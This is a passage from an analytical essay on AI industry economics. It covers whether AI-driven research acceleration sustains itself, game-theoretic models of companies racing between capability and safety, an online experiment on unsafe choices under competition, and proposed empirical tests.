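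To estimate the actual gain, the economists compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold and gives a loop gain of about 0.6 (9% × 6.5).

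The 9% figure may be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster work by staff doesn't speed up research by the same amount when experiments still need chips. But the figure is an average over more than a year, during which AI became more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain per point would be more than 17%, and the acceleration would already sustain itself.

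The threshold is just as uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates but use only one in the calculation. If research effort still triples each year, the other estimates give different thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 15% |
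| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a 9% gain would be enough. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows tenfold each year while algorithms still improve threefold each year, the threshold is about 32%.

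The conclusion that the acceleration doesn't yet sustain itself is plausible but weakly supported. In a METR note (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

They also describe three ways an acceleration could stop. Suppose training depends on two algorithms, and AI improves only one of them. Once that algorithm uses almost no computing, further improvements to it save almost nothing, and progress depends on the other one. Some algorithms also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Finally, some new algorithms may help only very large training runs, so a company could discover them faster than it could buy the chips to use them.

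An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might become much better at improving code, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at work that customers pay for. Capability would then grow faster, but this would add little to the revenue cycle.

Cunningham and colleagues include revenue in their model but have not estimated the strength of its effect. A rough calculation suggests it could matter about as much as AI research. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown by about 8% for each point. If better models caused all of that growth, and spending on training rose in proportion to revenue, the effect through revenue would have a strength of about 0.5 (0.08 × 6.5). Adding 0.6 for AI research gives a total slightly above one.

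Both figures are probably too high, because revenue also grows as more firms learn to use existing models. If the combined gain of the two loops had been well above one since 2024, the index should have risen faster and faster, especially as companies were adding chips and staff, but it has risen at a fairly steady rate. The combined gain was probably below one over that period, though perhaps not by much.

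### How competition changes the cycle

A company's loop gain includes revenue it takes from rivals. In the example, suppose rivals' customers provide $2 of the $3 from safety work and 50 cents of the $1.50 from capability research. The company's gain is still 0.93, but for the industry as a whole, a and c are both 1, so the gain is 0.56 and the extra dollar grows to about $2.30 instead of $14. Each company therefore has more reason to invest than the industry does collectively, as in Tsoy's model.

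Danger makes this problem worse, because a company that speeds up gets all of the extra revenue but bears only part of the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of such a race. In the model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much to slow itself down by doing safety work. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was.

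Each team can improve its chances of getting ahead by doing less safety work. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about one another's progress can also increase it, since a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety work to stay ahead. The weakest assumption is that each team chooses its level of safety once, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and restarted work several times as they learned more.

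*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of companies affects the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Companies divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the chance of catastrophe if one of them builds AGI. Above a certain number of companies, all of them race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

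The result supports mergers or limits on resources in some circumstances, but it assumes that the industry's resources are fixed. In practice, a new AI company usually brings new investors, so competition can increase total spending on both speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the danger depending on the number of companies.

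Governments could try to use money to change the balance between safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that buy computing and divide their spending between the two. In this model, higher computing prices make similar developers safer only if performance improves faster than safety as spending grows. Otherwise, they can reduce safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, but subsidizing a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rivals can do harm.

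People who fund safety work at the most responsible company risk freeing that company's own money for the race. The weakest part of the model is its assumption about how much safety each dollar buys. The results come from examples calculated with particular values, and nobody has measured the real values.

### Whether better safety research speeds up the race

Two models from late 2026 lead to opposite conclusions on this question. In Gan's model of three competing companies, safety research makes each step less dangerous, so the companies take bigger steps. If the research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tested with more productive safety research, this industry-wide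 risk compensation cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

This happens because the companies will accept little delay. Gan calculates how much danger one extra month must remove before they agree to it. On a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe equals 139 units, companies that follow a common rule accept a month's delay if it removes at least 0.25 units. Racing companies accept it only if it removes at least 8.3 units. Of those, 0.25 come from their preference for earlier profits, 0.5 from ignoring the danger they create for one another, and 7.5 from the commercial prize for arriving first.

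One company's restraint therefore achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts capability research almost to zero, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same cut by all three companies would achieve.

Gan's least secure assumption is the strength of the prize, which he fitted to an assumed speed. The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. Averaged over two ways of calculating it, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when that chance is 25%.

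Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that faster safety progress can help companies slow down. Two companies choose their speeds at every moment, while a line that marks the highest safe capability rises steadily. If either company crosses the line, both face a disaster that would end their profits. They can race, or they can "pace" by keeping to the line. Pacing is better for both if

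danger per year > (1 − g) × m.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and m is the rate at which profits grow when both race. The danger is an average for companies that start at the line and keep racing. If m is 20% a year and g is 0.6, pacing is better for both when the danger exceeds 8% a year. If g rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to 4%, because keeping to the line now slows growth less.

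The two companies may fail to pace even when pacing is better for both. They race when the danger is low. When it is high, pacing is a stable outcome but racing forever is not. At intermediate levels of danger, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Pacing is also harder when companies can hide new capabilities, because one can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Better information therefore makes the race safer here, the opposite of its effect in *Racing to the Precipice*.

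The model's weakest assumptions are that safety advances at a fixed rate regardless of what the companies spend, and that both companies know exactly where the line is. No such line exists for current AI systems, and companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so Gan's prediction seems closer to the present situation. Fudenberg and Koh's result would be more relevant if there were public limits on capability and evaluators who could report on internal models.

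Racing also isn't always a company's or country's best response to a rival. *Against racing to AGI* describes the choice as supporters of a race between countries see it: each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, but if only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer holding back together to racing each other. The paper argues that this view understates the danger of racing and treats the rival's choice as fixed, when cooperation or deterrence could change it.

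### An experiment with a simplified race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave under this kind of pressure in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online to act as companies developing a technology. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Participants played in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned 2 or 2.4 points immediately, compared with 0.6 or 1 for the safe one. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had moved further won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied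 by the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option.

In a game of the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose safely would get 59 points each. If both always chose the unsafe option with a maximum risk of 90%, each could expect about 7. But a player who made a single unsafe choice against someone who always played safe could expect 99 points, because that choice would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. The game therefore gave players a strong reason to get slightly ahead.

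The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People did not choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The more interesting results come from analyses the researchers chose later. In this table, p is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real effect, and the percentages assume that a player would otherwise choose the unsafe option half the time.

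| Comparison | Estimated effect | p |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum risk of 90% instead of 60% | A difference of 0.03 standard deviations | 0.84 |
| Opponent has just made an unsafe choice (simple analysis) | Unsafe choices rise from 50% to 70% | Below 0.001 |
| The same, in the analysis registered in advance | From 50% to 57% | 0.057 |
| One step further behind, after both players chose safely | From 50% to 57% | 0.048 |

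People probably respond to a rival's unsafe choices, but how strongly is uncertain. The smaller estimate comes from an analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, and those differences may explain part of the larger estimate.

The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the title suggests. When the researchers left out each player's first choice, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). A simpler analysis instead estimated that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose the unsafe option.

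The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. It differed from the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Participants made more unsafe choices at the higher risks according to a figure caption, but fewer according to the regression estimates and the discussion.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have chosen without competition. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt others too. Online volunteers playing for a few minutes may behave very differently from executives with staff, lawyers and regulators. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors, but it can't show how strongly AI companies respond to one another.

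### Tests of the cycle

Companies could measure several of the missing quantities. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity, and for data on how investors respond when capabilities improve. Similar tests would show whether safety work strengthens the revenue cycle.

| Test | Result that would strengthen the cycle | Result that would weaken it |
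|---|---|---|
| Offer randomly chosen business customers two models of equal ability, one with stronger safeguards | They pay more for the safer model | They pay no more, or go elsewhere |
| Give randomly chosen research teams the newest model and the others its predecessor | Each index point adds more than about 15% to their research | The gain is much smaller, or soon fades |
| Track the cost of each 1% improvement in training | The cost stays level or falls | The cost rises faster than AI makes research cheaper |
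| Compare the terms that investors offer before and after a safety result | They offer more money or better terms | They treat the result as a sign of delays |

The customer test should also record where the new sales come from. If most are taken from rivals, safety work helps the company much more than it speeds up the industry.

Redirecting the cycle means spending the extra money differently. One sign would be that safety's share of spending rises as revenue grows, while each dollar spent on safety still provides at least as much protection. A company could commit to this in advance by promising safety a share of new revenue instead of a fixed amount of computing, which would avoid the weakness in OpenAI's 20% pledge.

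Regular reports on compute could also test the two models of how companies respond to better safety research. If Gan is right, companies will put a larger share of their compute into capability research after a major safety advance. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, faster safety progress will make companies more willing to keep to an agreed limit, especially when they can see what their rivals have built. A useful comparison would need Anthropic's planned figures and the same figures from at least one rival, starting before the safety advance.
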